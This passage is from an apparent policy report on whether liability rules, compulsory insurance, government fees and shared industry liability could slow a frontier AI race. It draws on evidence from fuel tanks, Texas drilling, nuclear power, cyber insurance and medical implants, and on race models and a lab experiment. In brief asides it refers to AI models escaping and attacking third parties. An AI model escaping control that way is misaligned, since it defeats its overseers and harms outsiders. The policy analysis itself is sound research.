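Weil does not claim that punitive damages would deter developers in such cases. He suggests requiring developers to carry insurance that increases with a model's dangerous abilities, so that they would have to persuade an insurer to cover them before training or deployment. He also mentions requiring approval before release, as for new medicines. Either requirement would rely on a third party's permission beforehand rather than the threat of damages afterward. Liability could also come too late if AI improved very quickly,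 because the first lawsuits would still be in court when developers were deciding whether to release far more dangerous models.

### Making rivals pay the excess

If a frontier developer could not pay for all the harm it caused, Friedman would make the other frontier developers pay the rest. He calls this shared residual liability and models it on the American state associations that make insurers cover the customers of a bankrupt competitor. Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, estimated from figures such as the computing power it uses, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

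Suppose five developers are each worth $200 billion, and one of them causes the $1 trillion disaster. It pays $200 billion, and the other four pay $200 billion each if their shares are equal. The victims are paid in full if the companies can turn their whole value into cash, but the entire industry is bankrupt. A larger disaster would again leave victims short. Weil says a related rule, which lets a victim collect from any of several responsible parties, raises the largest payable harm by less than a factor of ten.

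The arrangement gives a developer about to release a model no new reason to wait, because it still can't lose more than $200 billion. Its four rivals would each save $1 billion on average if it tested, because the test cuts their chance of paying $200 billion from 1% to 0.5%. Friedman therefore expects them to monitor the developer and demand safer practices.

#### Watching a competitor

The rivals have a free-rider problem. If it cost $1.5 billion to inspect the developer and persuade it to test, no rival would pay that alone to save $1 billion, although together they would save $4 billion. They could share the cost, but each would prefer the others to pay.

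Rivals would also gain from calling a developer's model dangerous even if it were safe, because some of its customers would switch to them if the developer waited. The developer would therefore have reason to distrust the rivals' inspectors, and a neutral auditor would probably be more useful.

Rivals cannot inspect a developer without its permission. A developer that gains nothing from an inspection will admit its rivals only if they also admit it, or if they pay. Friedman therefore imagines agreements between the firms on safety practices, audits and shared alignment tools, and suggests an exemption from competition law to protect them. His proposal makes an agreement more attractive, but the firms still have to reach one, whereas a charge would give each firm its own reason to slow down.

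Without an agreement, shared liability could speed up the race. In Tan's example, a liability of 50 that only the leader pays after a disaster raises the racing threshold from 12.5 to 25. If the follower also had to pay 50 after the leader's disaster, the threshold would fall back to 12.5, because a player that expected its rival to deploy could no longer avoid the charge by waiting. Both players would still have more to gain from a deal, since they would lose more by racing.

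#### The careful firm's share

A careful firm can do little to reduce what it might owe for other firms. Friedman intends the formula to reward safety, but two developers with the same computing power, model size and revenue would owe the same share even if only one of them ran the extra tests. A large, careful company could owe more than a small, reckless one. In the example with five firms, a careful firm's shareholders could lose everything even if the firm made no mistakes.

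The safest rule Friedman considers is that rivals start paying only after the responsible firm goes bankrupt, which leaves that firm with as much to lose as before. He worries that this could destroy a firm on the verge of a safety breakthrough, or hand its staff and models to someone worse, so he also discusses having rivals pay above a fixed sum. If that sum were $50 billion, the extra quarter of testing would save the developer only $0.25 billion, compared with $1 billion if it had to exhaust its own assets first. He suggests treating the rivals' payments as loans that the responsible firm would have to repay, which would restore some of its incentive.

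Friedman acknowledges that the rivals owe nothing unless a court first finds a developer liable, and nobody hurt in the break-ins of 2026 has yet won damages from OpenAI. *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, a shorter version of his proposal, leaves the details of which firms belong and which events count to his full paper. Those details matter because a firm just below the membership threshold could race without paying for harm other firms cause.

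### A government fee set by experts

Trout would have the government insure developers against disasters that private insurers cannot cover. Every developer training a model above a certain size would have to join and pay a fee before each training run. A government agency would estimate how bad each kind of disaster would be, and surveyed experts, including people at the AI companies, would estimate how likely it was. The fee would reflect both estimates.

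The main difficulty is getting honest answers, because developers know the most about their models but want a low fee. Trout proposes the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. It pays people more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted.

#### How the truth serum works

Suppose ten experts each say whether a training run of a given size has more than a 1% chance of causing a certain disaster within five years, and predict what share of the group will say yes. People tend to treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think, so suppose the experts who believe the answer is yes predict 30%, and those who believe it is no predict 15%.

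Four of the ten people say yes, twice the typical prediction of about 20% (a geometric mean). Each person who says yes earns 0.70 points, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the actual share to the predicted share. No is less common than predicted (60% against about 79%), so each person who says no loses 0.27 points. The example leaves out a second score, which rewards accurate predictions. The survey converts the points into money.

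The experts who said no would have earned more by saying yes, but they had no way to know that. Each expected the group's answers to match their own prediction. The table shows the points they expected, assuming everyone else was honest.

| Expert's real opinion | Expected points for saying yes | Expected points for saying no |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | +0.49 | −0.14 |
| No | −0.10 | +0.03 |

Under this method, each kind of expert expects to do best by telling the truth. The method doesn't require checking answers against real outcomes, which makes it useful for questions about disasters that have never occurred. But without that check, it can't correct a mistake that the experts share.

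A developer would give up a few points to cut a fee of billions. Trout suggests that the agency ignore a developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee, and make sure that most of the experts have no stake in the fee. Companies could still agree to understate one another's risks, but each would gain by breaking the agreement and raising its competitors' fees. He also suggests fining companies for such agreements and rewarding whistleblowers.

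The method also fails if the experts have recently seen each other's opinions, because they could then predict each other's answers without relying on their own opinions. Trout would therefore ban participants from running private surveys beforehand. But public surveys of AI researchers already exist, and if the agency published its results each year, they would create the same problem for the next survey.

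#### When the developer pays

Suppose the fee covered the $800 billion of harm that a developer worth $200 billion could not pay for. The fee would be $8 billion at a 1% risk and $4 billion at 0.5%. If the developer could get the lower fee by testing for another quarter, it would wait. But Trout recommends basing the fee on effective compute (the amount of calculation used in training, adjusted for improvements in efficiency) and fixing the scale until the next survey, so more testing would not change the fee.

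Trout criticises nuclear power's fees for this fault. The government set them by multiplying a plant's maximum output by a fixed number, so they could have encouraged operators to choose smaller plants but not to take more care in any other way. His own fee would likewise encourage developers to train smaller models, or fewer of them. A developer deciding whether to release a model has already paid the $8 billion and can't get it back by waiting.

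Safety research could lower every developer's fees in later years by convincing the experts that models of a given size had become safer. Since all would benefit, each might leave the research to the others, so Trout would use the fees to match what developers spend on it. The formula, quadratic financing, favours projects with many supporters. A project that received $1 million from each of five developers would get $25 million in total, while the government would add nothing to $5 million from a single developer.

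#### A price for extinction

To set a fee for human extinction, the agency would have to put a value on it. American regulators use about $10 million per life, according to the interviewer in AXRP. For 8 billion people, that comes to $80 quadrillion, without counting anyone who might have been born later. A developer would owe $80 billion for a training run with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction.

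The experts' answers could easily make the fee impossible to pay. Friedman cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert gave AI a 5% chance of causing an extinction-level event, and a tenth of the experts put the chance at 25% or higher. Spreading the 5% over 1,000 training runs would give a fee of $4 trillion per run, which amounts to a ban. Using the average instead of the median would probably raise the fee. The agency would be deciding whether to allow frontier AI at all, and a government that did not want a ban would be tempted to leave extinction out of the fee.

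Trout also notes that a government, like a company, could never pay a claim if everybody died, so the part of the fee that covers extinction would be a Pigouvian tax. It would affect developers just as much, because they pay in advance whether or not anyone is left to compensate. But the usual financial reason for such a scheme, to limit what the government might have to pay later, would not apply to extinction.

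### Public money behind private insurers

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three tiers of insurance. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would cover recurring losses that are not catastrophic, and the federal government would reinsure rare disasters. Stetler draws on federal schemes for nuclear accidents, terrorism, crops and floods, and wants to avoid a licensing system that depends on predicting what a model will do.

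*Underwriting the Agent Economy* supports a similar structure, in which a promise of public money would stop insurers from suddenly withdrawing.

Government cover could encourage developers to race. Suppose the $200 billion developer buys $20 billion of private cover and the government pays the other $980 billion of damages for free. If the private premium matches the risk exactly, another quarter of testing saves the developer $0.1 billion. Without the scheme, it would save $1 billion because the developer's own assets would be at stake. The developer would have much less to lose from a disaster, and its lenders would probably charge it less to borrow for the next model because they would no longer compete with victims for its assets.

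*Underwriting the Agent Economy* credits the nuclear backstop with giving electric utilities the cover they needed to make plants worth building. This is a success for a new industry that the public wants, but in a race a similar backstop would help the competitors spend more.

However, developers may already expect a free rescue. Trout calls the resulting carelessness "charity hazard" and says it arises only when the disaster is large enough to force the government to respond and the industry is important enough that the government would keep it from failing. A formal scheme could then reduce the subsidy by charging developers for a promise of rescue that they now get free. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* adds that a government that commits in advance can ask for security measures, transparency and premiums in return.

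Whether the scheme slows anyone depends on the premium and conditions the government sets. If the premium matched the risk, the developer would pay $9.8 billion for an immediate release and $4.9 billion after the extra testing, so it would test. It would also wait if the government refused to reinsure an untested model, but then the government would be issuing the licences Stetler hopes to avoid. Politicians who want their country to win the race would have reason to keep the premium low and the conditions light.

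### Paying before the catastrophe or after it

The table applies each proposal to the developer worth $200 billion, assuming that the developer can pay the charge and that, unless stated otherwise, the charge matches the risk. Waiting costs $2 billion, so the developer waits only if doing so saves more than that.

| Proposal | Who pays for harm beyond the developer's means | When | Developer's saving from waiting ($ billion) |
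|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary strict liability | Nobody | Never | 1.0 |
| Weil's punitive damages | Developer | After a near miss | 5.0 |
| The same, limited to nine times compensation | Developer, in part | After a near miss | 1.45 |
| Friedman's shared liability | Rivals | After the catastrophe | 1.0 |
| Trout's fee, based on computing power | Developer | Before training | 1.0 |
| A similar fee that falls after testing | Developer | Before release | 5.0 |
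| Three tiers, free federal reinsurance | Taxpayers | After the catastrophe | 0.1 |
| Three tiers, federal premium that matches the risk | Developer | Before release | 5.0 |

Charging a developer before a catastrophe solves the problem of collection, because the developer still has money and the courts still work. Friedman's rivals pay only afterwards, when investors may be selling the shares of every AI company, and they would pay nothing after an extinction.

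Under Weil's proposal, a developer pays before a catastrophe only if a near miss happens first. A developer can ignore the threat of liability if it expects a disaster to come without a near miss, or if its executives don't believe the risk is real. It would owe a fee, however, whatever its executives believe.

A fee can also come too early to affect a developer's decision to release a model. The charges that make the developer wait all depend on that model's risk at the time of the decision. To charge a tested model less than an untested one, someone would have to examine both before release, and each week of examination would delay a product that a rival might launch first.

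## What liability and compulsory cover did in other dangerous industries

An American gas station pays less for insurance if it replaces an old fuel tank with a better one. Michigan switched its gas stations to this kind of insurance while neighbouring states did not, so economists could compare the leaks. The insurer needs to know little more than the tank's age, its material and whether the site has leaked before, whereas a frontier model is much harder to examine.

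### Fuel tanks in Michigan

Buried steel fuel tanks rust, and the leaking fuel can reach drinking water. Since the late 1980s, federal rules have required tank owners to hold at least $1 million of cover for each leak. Many gas stations are small businesses, and cleaning up a bad leak can cost more than the station will ever earn, so without cover many owners could not pay for the damage.

Tank owners could buy private insurance or join a state fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds, which typically charged about $100 a year per tank, whatever its condition, and got the rest of their money from a fuel tax. By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois raised its tax and kept its fund running. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 its tank owners had to insure privately.

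Private insurers charged more for riskier tanks. Zurich charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled one more than 35 years old. In 1997, another insurer would not cover a typical bare steel system from 1975.

Yin, Kunreuther and White's *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011) used state records of about 236,000 tanks to compare leaks before and after the switch.

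| State | Leaks a year per 100 sites, 1990–94 | Leaks a year per 100 sites, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (state fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (state fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Tank leaks became rarer everywhere, partly because federal rules required better tanks by the end of 1998. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 leaks per 100 sites more than Illinois's. Over eight years, that difference comes to about 3,200 avoided leaks, which would have cost about $400 million to clean up.

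The estimate may be somewhat high. Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve. If its leak rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have been 3.5, not 2.56, and the estimated number of leaks prevented by the insurance would be about 2,000 instead of 3,200. Owners with private insurance might also have hidden leaks, since Zurich raised premiums by 10–20% after a leak. Yin and colleagues think this unlikely, because the fine for not reporting was $11,000 a day and buyers usually test a site before buying it. The study covers only one state that switched, and Yin and colleagues hoped that others would repeat it in the nine states that later closed their funds.

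About half of Michigan's extra improvement came from stations that stayed open and took old tanks out of service, and the other half came from stations that closed. Michigan had no more closures than Illinois, but the stations that closed there were leakier and seem to have closed sooner. Many Illinois stations closed in 1999, just after the federal deadline, and by then most of Michigan's substandard stations had already closed or improved.

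For an owner with three 25-year-old tanks, replacing them a year early saved about $3,300 in premiums and cost about $2,700, mostly in interest, so the premium worked as an incentive to replace them. An average leak cost $125,000 to clean up and the policies paid up to $1 million, so the premium reflected nearly all the expected cleanup cost. A $20 billion AI policy, by contrast, would cover only 2% of a $1 trillion disaster.

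The study compares two kinds of insurance, not insured owners with uninsured ones who were merely liable. It is therefore better evidence of the danger of a cheap public scheme, such as free federal reinsurance for AI, than of the value of a mandate. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) makes the wider case for insurance, arguing that small tank owners escape fines by going bankrupt and ignore rules about precautions, and that insurance can succeed where fines and rules fail.

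### Oil and gas drillers in Texas

An oil driller that goes bankrupt can leave the state to plug its wells and clean up its pollution. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring drillers to obtain private cover for these costs, usually a bond from a company that promised to pay if the driller did not. According to the American Economic Association, the companies that sold the cover based their prices on a driller's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage.

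Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used Texas's administrative records to study the effects of the state's insurance requirement for oil and gas producers. Small firms produced less, and their environmental record improved substantially. Some left the industry. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records, but some high-cost drilling stopped where the harm may have exceeded the value of the oil.

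This is what Shavell's theory predicts. The firms with the least to lose had been taking risks they could not pay for, and the requirement affected them most. Overall, though, most of the dangerous activity moved to other firms. If an insurance mandate pushed a weak AI developer out of business, its engineers, customers and chips would probably go to its rivals too.

Having fewer developers might still reduce racing risk, as having fewer teams did in the example from Armstrong and colleagues' race model. But Texas's larger drillers already had better environmental records, and the largest AI developers are not necessarily the most careful, so a mandate that only the richest could meet might exclude more careful developers.

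Under Texas's 2001 requirement, a driller with 100 or more wells could post a bond of $250,000, or at most $2,500 a well, far less than it usually costs to plug one. Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* reports that 31 companies, worth more than $50 billion, filed for bankruptcy in Texas in a single year during the coronavirus pandemic and left many wells abandoned. Virginia Palacios, head of the campaign group Commission Shift, said taxpayers would be "on the hook" for plugging them. The bonds discouraged careless small firms in ordinary years but could not cover plugging costs in a slump when many drillers failed together. A serious AI accident could cause a similar slump by driving investors away from every developer at once.

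### Nuclear power

Nuclear power has the compulsory cover most like the schemes proposed for frontier AI, and Trout modelled his capped liability on it. Under the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 and extended to the end of 2065, the owner of a large reactor must carry $500 million of private liability insurance for each site. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all large US reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, at no more than about $25 million a year. With about 95 reactors, the two layers come to roughly $16 billion. Nobody is liable for harm above that, and Congress has promised only to consider what else to do for the victims.

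After a very large accident, most of the money would therefore come from companies that had nothing to do with it. A company whose only reactor caused $16 billion of damage would contribute $166 million, about 1% of the total, and other owners would contribute the same amount for each of their reactors. Friedman's plan for AI also makes competitors pay, but in its safest version they pay only after the responsible firm has run out of money.

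The risk of destroying their own plant gives reactor owners another reason to be careful. When part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, insurers paid roughly $70 million in claims and legal costs, but cleaning up the damaged reactor cost about $1 billion. An AI developer may not lose anything comparable, because a model that escapes and attacks a third party leaves the developer's data centres undamaged.

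#### The liability cap as a subsidy

Critics call the cap a subsidy, because reactor owners do not have to buy insurance against harm above it. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated in 1990 that the subsidy was worth about $22 million a year per reactor under the rules of the time. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes recalculated this as about $2.3 million in 1998, and the Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000 in 2008. The highest estimate is more than 35 times the lowest, even though nuclear power has decades of operating records. An estimate for frontier AI would probably be even less certain.

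The cap also helped persuade utilities to build reactors, so here a liability law sped up a dangerous activity. Orders for new American reactors stopped in the late 1970s, but they had been falling since before Three Mile Island, and rising costs, slower growth in electricity demand and stricter regulation probably mattered more than liability.

#### Inspections after Three Mile Island

Nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. Experienced staff, many of them borrowed from other utilities, visit each plant, grade it and tell its managers how it compares with the rest. The utilities also own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their own plants and bases its premiums partly on the institute's grades.

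Safety improved. The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by around 2000. It is hard to say how much insurers or the institute contributed, because the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission also imposed many new requirements after the accident and operators were gaining experience. Every plant joined the institute, so researchers can't compare members with non-members. This makes the nuclear evidence weaker than Michigan's.

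One case suggests that the institute needed the regulator. According to Joseph Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), it criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the commission shut the plant after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute's complaints to the board helped force out the company's top executives, but only after the shutdown.

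Utilities could inspect each other because they mostly did not compete. Each sold electricity in its own region, usually at prices set by the state, so they could share safety lessons without helping a competitor. They also shared a reputation, since a second meltdown anywhere could have turned the public against them all. Trout thinks an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island would damage the whole AI industry. That would give developers a reason to watch each other, but unlike the utilities, they would still be rivals.

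### Cyber insurance

The institute's inspectors knew how to run a reactor and spent days inside each plant, whereas cyber insurers usually assess customers with a questionnaire.

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, trace the cyber insurance market back to a 2002 California law that made companies tell people when their personal data had been stolen. People then sued, and insurers began to cover the legal costs. By 2012 the Department of Homeland Security hoped that these insurers would improve computer security the way fire insurers had spread the use of sprinklers, by learning from claims which precautions worked and charging less to companies that took them. Because policies renewed every year, insurers could also change their requirements faster than any regulator.

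Schwarcz and Wolff say cyber insurers could not easily tell good security from bad. A questionnaire might ask whether a company uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. The company could truthfully say yes and still have old accounts without it. Most insurers therefore based premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so a company that spent more on security would pay the same premium as a similar company that spent less.

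Past claims did not help cyber insurers much in predicting future ones, because attackers change their methods. In 2019 and 2020 a surge of ransomware claims took insurers by surprise, and many customers' premiums doubled or tripled. Schwarcz and Wolff write in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that insurers did not always know which safeguards a customer had in place when it was attacked, partly because the insurers' own lawyers sometimes kept this out of the record. Brokers and customers also pressed for light checks, and an insurer that insisted on thorough ones risked losing business.

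They argue from the history of the market and do not compare break-ins at insured and uninsured companies the way Yin and colleagues compared leaks, so they cannot rule out that companies would have been even less secure without insurance. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* partly credits insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that many insurers require it, but doubt that insurers check how well customers use it or know which precautions matter most.

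Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, are more hopeful about AI insurance. They note that American cyber insurance began with small policies and is now a $16.6 billion business, and they expect AI insurance to grow in the same way. That is a good reason to think insurers will eventually sell the cover, but a large insurance market can pay for accidents without preventing them.

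Frontier AI has most of the problems that cyber insurers failed to overcome. The technology changes quickly, companies rarely have to report incidents, and experts disagree about which safeguards work. Many businesses also depend on the same few systems, so one failure could lead to many claims at once. Cyber insurers responded to that danger by excluding attacks by governments and attacks on critical infrastructure. Insurers are excluding AI-related damage too, and Allen cites a report that state regulators approved more than 80% of their requests to do so.

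The most helpful difference is that there would be fewer customers. An insurer could afford to send engineers to five frontier developers but not to thousands of small policyholders. Schwarcz and Wolff would rather rely on regulation, starting with compulsory reports of incidents. They approve of California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards but limits the penalty to $1 million even for an incident that kills more than 50 people. The United States took about twenty years to pass a law requiring reports of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, a delay they blame on the hope that insurers would collect the data.

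### Medical implants

The closest evidence on whether liability slows new technology comes from medical implants. Vitek, the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints, went bankrupt in June 1990 after its implants began to break up inside patients. The patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a plastic used in the joints. Each joint contained about five cents' worth of the plastic, and DuPont had earned a few thousand dollars in total from supplying it. DuPont faced 651 lawsuits and won every one that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

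People with silicone breast implants were also suing, and some sued the companies that had supplied the silicone. DuPont stopped selling its materials to makers of permanent implants of any kind, including heart valves. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped in 1992. In a survey from that time, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits.

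*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) used 46,645 American medical device patents, applied for between 1985 and 1995, to compare categories made up mostly of implants with other devices. It left out jaw and breast implants because patients might have avoided those anyway. After 1990, patents in the implant categories fell by 36% relative to the others. Applications to the Food and Drug Administration for approval of high-risk implants fell by about half relative to other high-risk devices, though this figure is based on rougher data.

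The fall in patents ranged from 18% to 38% across companies of different sizes. It was smallest for the six largest patent holders, which could offer suppliers insurance or find materials abroad. American companies lost ground to foreign ones, which had easier access to suppliers outside the United States. Foreign companies' patents in Britain, France and Germany show no clear change, so the study offers little evidence that the missing American work moved abroad.

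#### Which part of the industry slowed

Suppliers responded to liability by leaving the implant market, but liability did not slow their own research. Patents for the polymers used in implants did not decline, even at DuPont, because implants were a tiny part of the suppliers' business.

A frontier developer resembles DuPont more than Vitek, since it sells a general-purpose input that other companies build into their products. If a hospital's use of a model led to expensive lawsuits, the developer could stop selling to hospitals and keep training its next model at full speed. The public would lose useful medical software. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where this kind of withdrawal could happen, because many of the companies that build on AI are small and could go bankrupt, leaving the large supplier as the only defendant worth suing. A rule that covered training and internal use would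 remove this option, since a developer can't stop training without leaving the race.

*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2026) looked at lawsuits against leading medical device companies. The sued companies and others making the same kind of device introduced fewer new products, but their patenting did not slow down. This makes it more plausible that a frontier developer facing lawsuits would sell less but keep racing in-house.

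#### When liability encourages research

Liability does not usually reduce innovation, judging by two earlier studies that Galasso and Luo discuss. In one, by Viscusi and Moore (1993), large American firms that paid more for liability insurance also spent a larger share of their revenue on research. In the other, by Galasso and Luo themselves, inventors patented fewer medical devices after states reduced doctors' liability for malpractice. Liability makes products riskier to sell, but it also gives firms a reason to invent safer ones. The first study shows only a correlation, and both concern ordinary injuries, not catastrophes.

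DuPont's case was different because the legal costs were thousands of times its sales and it had no obvious way to avoid being sued except to stop selling. It had already warned customers that its materials were not made for medical use. Liability would be more likely to lead AI developers to do safety research if courts or insurers rewarded it. If developers expected to be sued whatever they did, they would have more reason to withdraw products.

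In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers of implant materials from most of this liability, provided they did not help to design or make the implant. Implant patents recovered over the next four to five years, but no surge made up for the shortfall, so the missing inventions were probably lost rather than delayed. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, without subtracting the value of any injuries avoided because there were fewer faulty implants. Developers and their insurers would know from this history that a legislature can withdraw liability when it slows a valued industry. A government that saw AI as a contest with another country would have more reason to do so.

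### Did these industries race?

The table compares the five industries with frontier AI.

| Industry | Companies | Technology | Record of past losses | Foreign rivals | Prize for being first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel tanks | About 65,000 sites in three states | Changes slowly | Thousands of leaks a year | None, since stations serve local drivers | None |
| Texas drilling | Many, mostly small | Mature | Long | Yes, but a driller cannot move its wells | Small |
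| Nuclear power | Dozens of utilities | A few designs that change slowly | Long for faults, very short for disasters | Almost none | None |
| Customers of cyber insurers | Thousands in many industries | Changes quickly | Patchy | Depends on the industry | Depends on the industry |
| Medical implants | Many makers, a few large suppliers | Changes with each device | Mass lawsuits came as a surprise | Yes | A patent on each device |
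| Frontier AI | A handful | Changes within months | Some escapes, no catastrophe | Yes, especially in China | Possibly most of the market |

None of these studies measures racing, and in most of the industries there was little to race for. A gas station that closed for a week to replace its tanks lost a week's sales, and most of its customers probably came back. Implant makers come closest, because a patent rewards whoever applies first, but there were thousands of patents to win and losing one did not put a company out of the market. The effects in Michigan and Texas therefore come from industries where companies lost little by waiting, and the same charge would probably slow a frontier developer less.

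In the early 1930s, a Texas landowner could keep all the oil that came up through a well, even if it had flowed from under a neighbour's land, so neighbours raced to drill before the oil was gone. Making drillers pay for spills would not have stopped this, because neighbours could still take any oil a driller left in the ground. Texas slowed the race by limiting how much each well could produce, and in 1931 the governor sent the National Guard into the East Texas field to shut down the wells.

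## Racing motives that a damages bill does not reach

AI developers race for a prize, as the Texas oil drillers did, but some of their speed comes from ignoring the risk they impose on others. Charging them for that risk could lead them to take it into account. If disregard for other people's losses explained most of the race, their other motives would hardly matter.

### How much of the speed the prize explains

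Gan quantifies the two causes with a model of three labs. The labs start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and finish with AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers. A slower lab has more time to learn about safety before it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer running dangerous systems. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

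At full speed, each lab spends half its computing power on capability research, and the labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. These figures are judgments, mostly taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan compares this race with a rule that sets the same share of computing power for capability research at every lab, chosen to maximise the labs' joint value. Under that rule, the share would be 0.06% and the labs would take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

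Gan explains the difference with a hurdle, the monthly cut in accumulated risk that would persuade a lab to accept one more month of delay:

Hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × s

N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%. The winner receives a share s of the industry's final value as a prize, and Gan sets s at a half. κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning. At Gan's value of 7.5%, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

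With three labs, a lab accepts delay only if each month cuts the risk by about 8.3%. Under the common rule, 0.25% is enough. Part of the lab's hurdle, 0.75%, is three times the common rule's because a lab that speeds up endangers all three labs but counts only its own loss. The other 7.5% comes from the contest for the prize, which the common rule leaves out because some lab will win at any speed.

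Gan removes the causes one at a time to see how much each matters. The table gives the results for full-speed catastrophe risks of 75% and 25%. The two figures marked "about" are calculated from Gan's percentages.

| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without the contest | 12% | about 10% |
| Risk without the externality | 33% | about 8% |
| Risk under the common rule | 6% | 4% |
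| Extra risk, compared with the common rule, that disappears with the contest if the contest goes first | 91% | 69% |
| The same, if the externality goes first | 39% | 20% |
| Average of these two percentages | 65% | 44% |

The order matters because the two causes multiply each other's effects. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the harm it might cause will accept three times as much risk for the same chance of a prize.

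Gan does not discuss liability. In the model's closest case, the one without the externality, each lab counts the whole loss its research risks causing the three labs, as it would if it had to compensate the other two. Because a catastrophe leaves every lab with nothing, the labs would have to pay in advance, through a fee or premium that rose with their risk. On this reading, liability alone would close 61% of the gap between racing and the common rule at the higher risk, and 80% at the lower one.

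That is a large effect, but each lab's hurdle would still be 2.75% a month, or 11 times the common rule's. In the lower case it would be 2.3 times the common rule's. Counting harm to people outside the labs, which the model omits, would not remove this difference. If a catastrophe did nine times as much harm to outsiders as to the labs, full liability would cut each lab's hurdle to a tenth, but the ideal hurdle would also fall to a tenth, assuming that outsiders lose nothing by waiting. To offset the effect of the contest, a charge would have to be 11 times the expected harm, or 2.3 times in the lower case.

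These results depend on how fast the labs really race. Gan has no direct measure of what a head start is worth, so he assumes that labs spend half their computing power on capability research and sets the strength of the contest to match. If the full-speed race took less than about 13 months, no contest, however strong, would lead labs to spend that share.

Most other changes to the assumptions matter less. Doubling the length of the full-speed race to 36 months raises the contest's average share from 65% to 69%. The level of full-speed risk matters much more. When the contest is removed first, its share falls to 58% at a risk of 20%, 35% at 15%, and zero at about 12%.

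Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median risk estimates of 5% to 10%. With those figures, impatience and the externality would be enough to explain the race in the model, and liability would look much more promising. Gan argues that the model's risk should be higher than these general estimates because the model assumes a full-speed race. That is reasonable, but how much of the race the model attributes to the contest still depends on a probability that nobody knows.

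### A larger penalty in a laboratory race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people respond to a private penalty for taking risks. They paired strangers online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In each round, a participant chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more points that round. After the first five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them.

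The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. This maximum was the only difference between the groups.

The analysis covered 338 of the 471 people recruited. These participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Raising the maximum risk from 10% to 60% therefore cut unsafe choices by eight percentage points, about a third of a standard deviation, and raising it to 90% did not reduce them further. The planned test compared only the 60% and 90% groups and found no difference. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group later. They had also expected people with a taste for gambling to choose Unsafe more often, but found no sign of it.

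The rules of the game help explain why the penalty did so little. Suppose a game lasts nine rounds, the expected length, and the rival always chooses Safe. A participant who also always chooses Safe ties and finishes with 59 points. A participant who chooses Unsafe just once wins the whole prize, with only a 10% chance of a setback even in the harshest group, and can expect about 99 points. If the rival always chooses Unsafe, a participant in the harshest group can expect 6.8 points from always choosing Unsafe and 5.4 from always choosing Safe. These figures are calculated from the rules and do not appear in the paper. They show that a penalty proportional to carelessness does not deter a small lapse that wins the whole prize.

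The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's last move. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a participant would do so were about 2.4 times as high. The evidence for an effect of falling behind, which the paper's title emphasises, is weaker. Participants who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but once the analysis allowed for earlier moves, the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions, and it applied when both players had just chosen Safe. After a participant's own Unsafe choice, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their planned tests had found nothing, so another experiment would have to confirm them.

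Every group had a rival and a prize, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without them. The stakes were a few pounds, the penalty never exceeded what the participant had earned in the race, and the experiment didn't include harm to anyone else. A company facing a bill larger than its profits might respond more strongly than the participants did.

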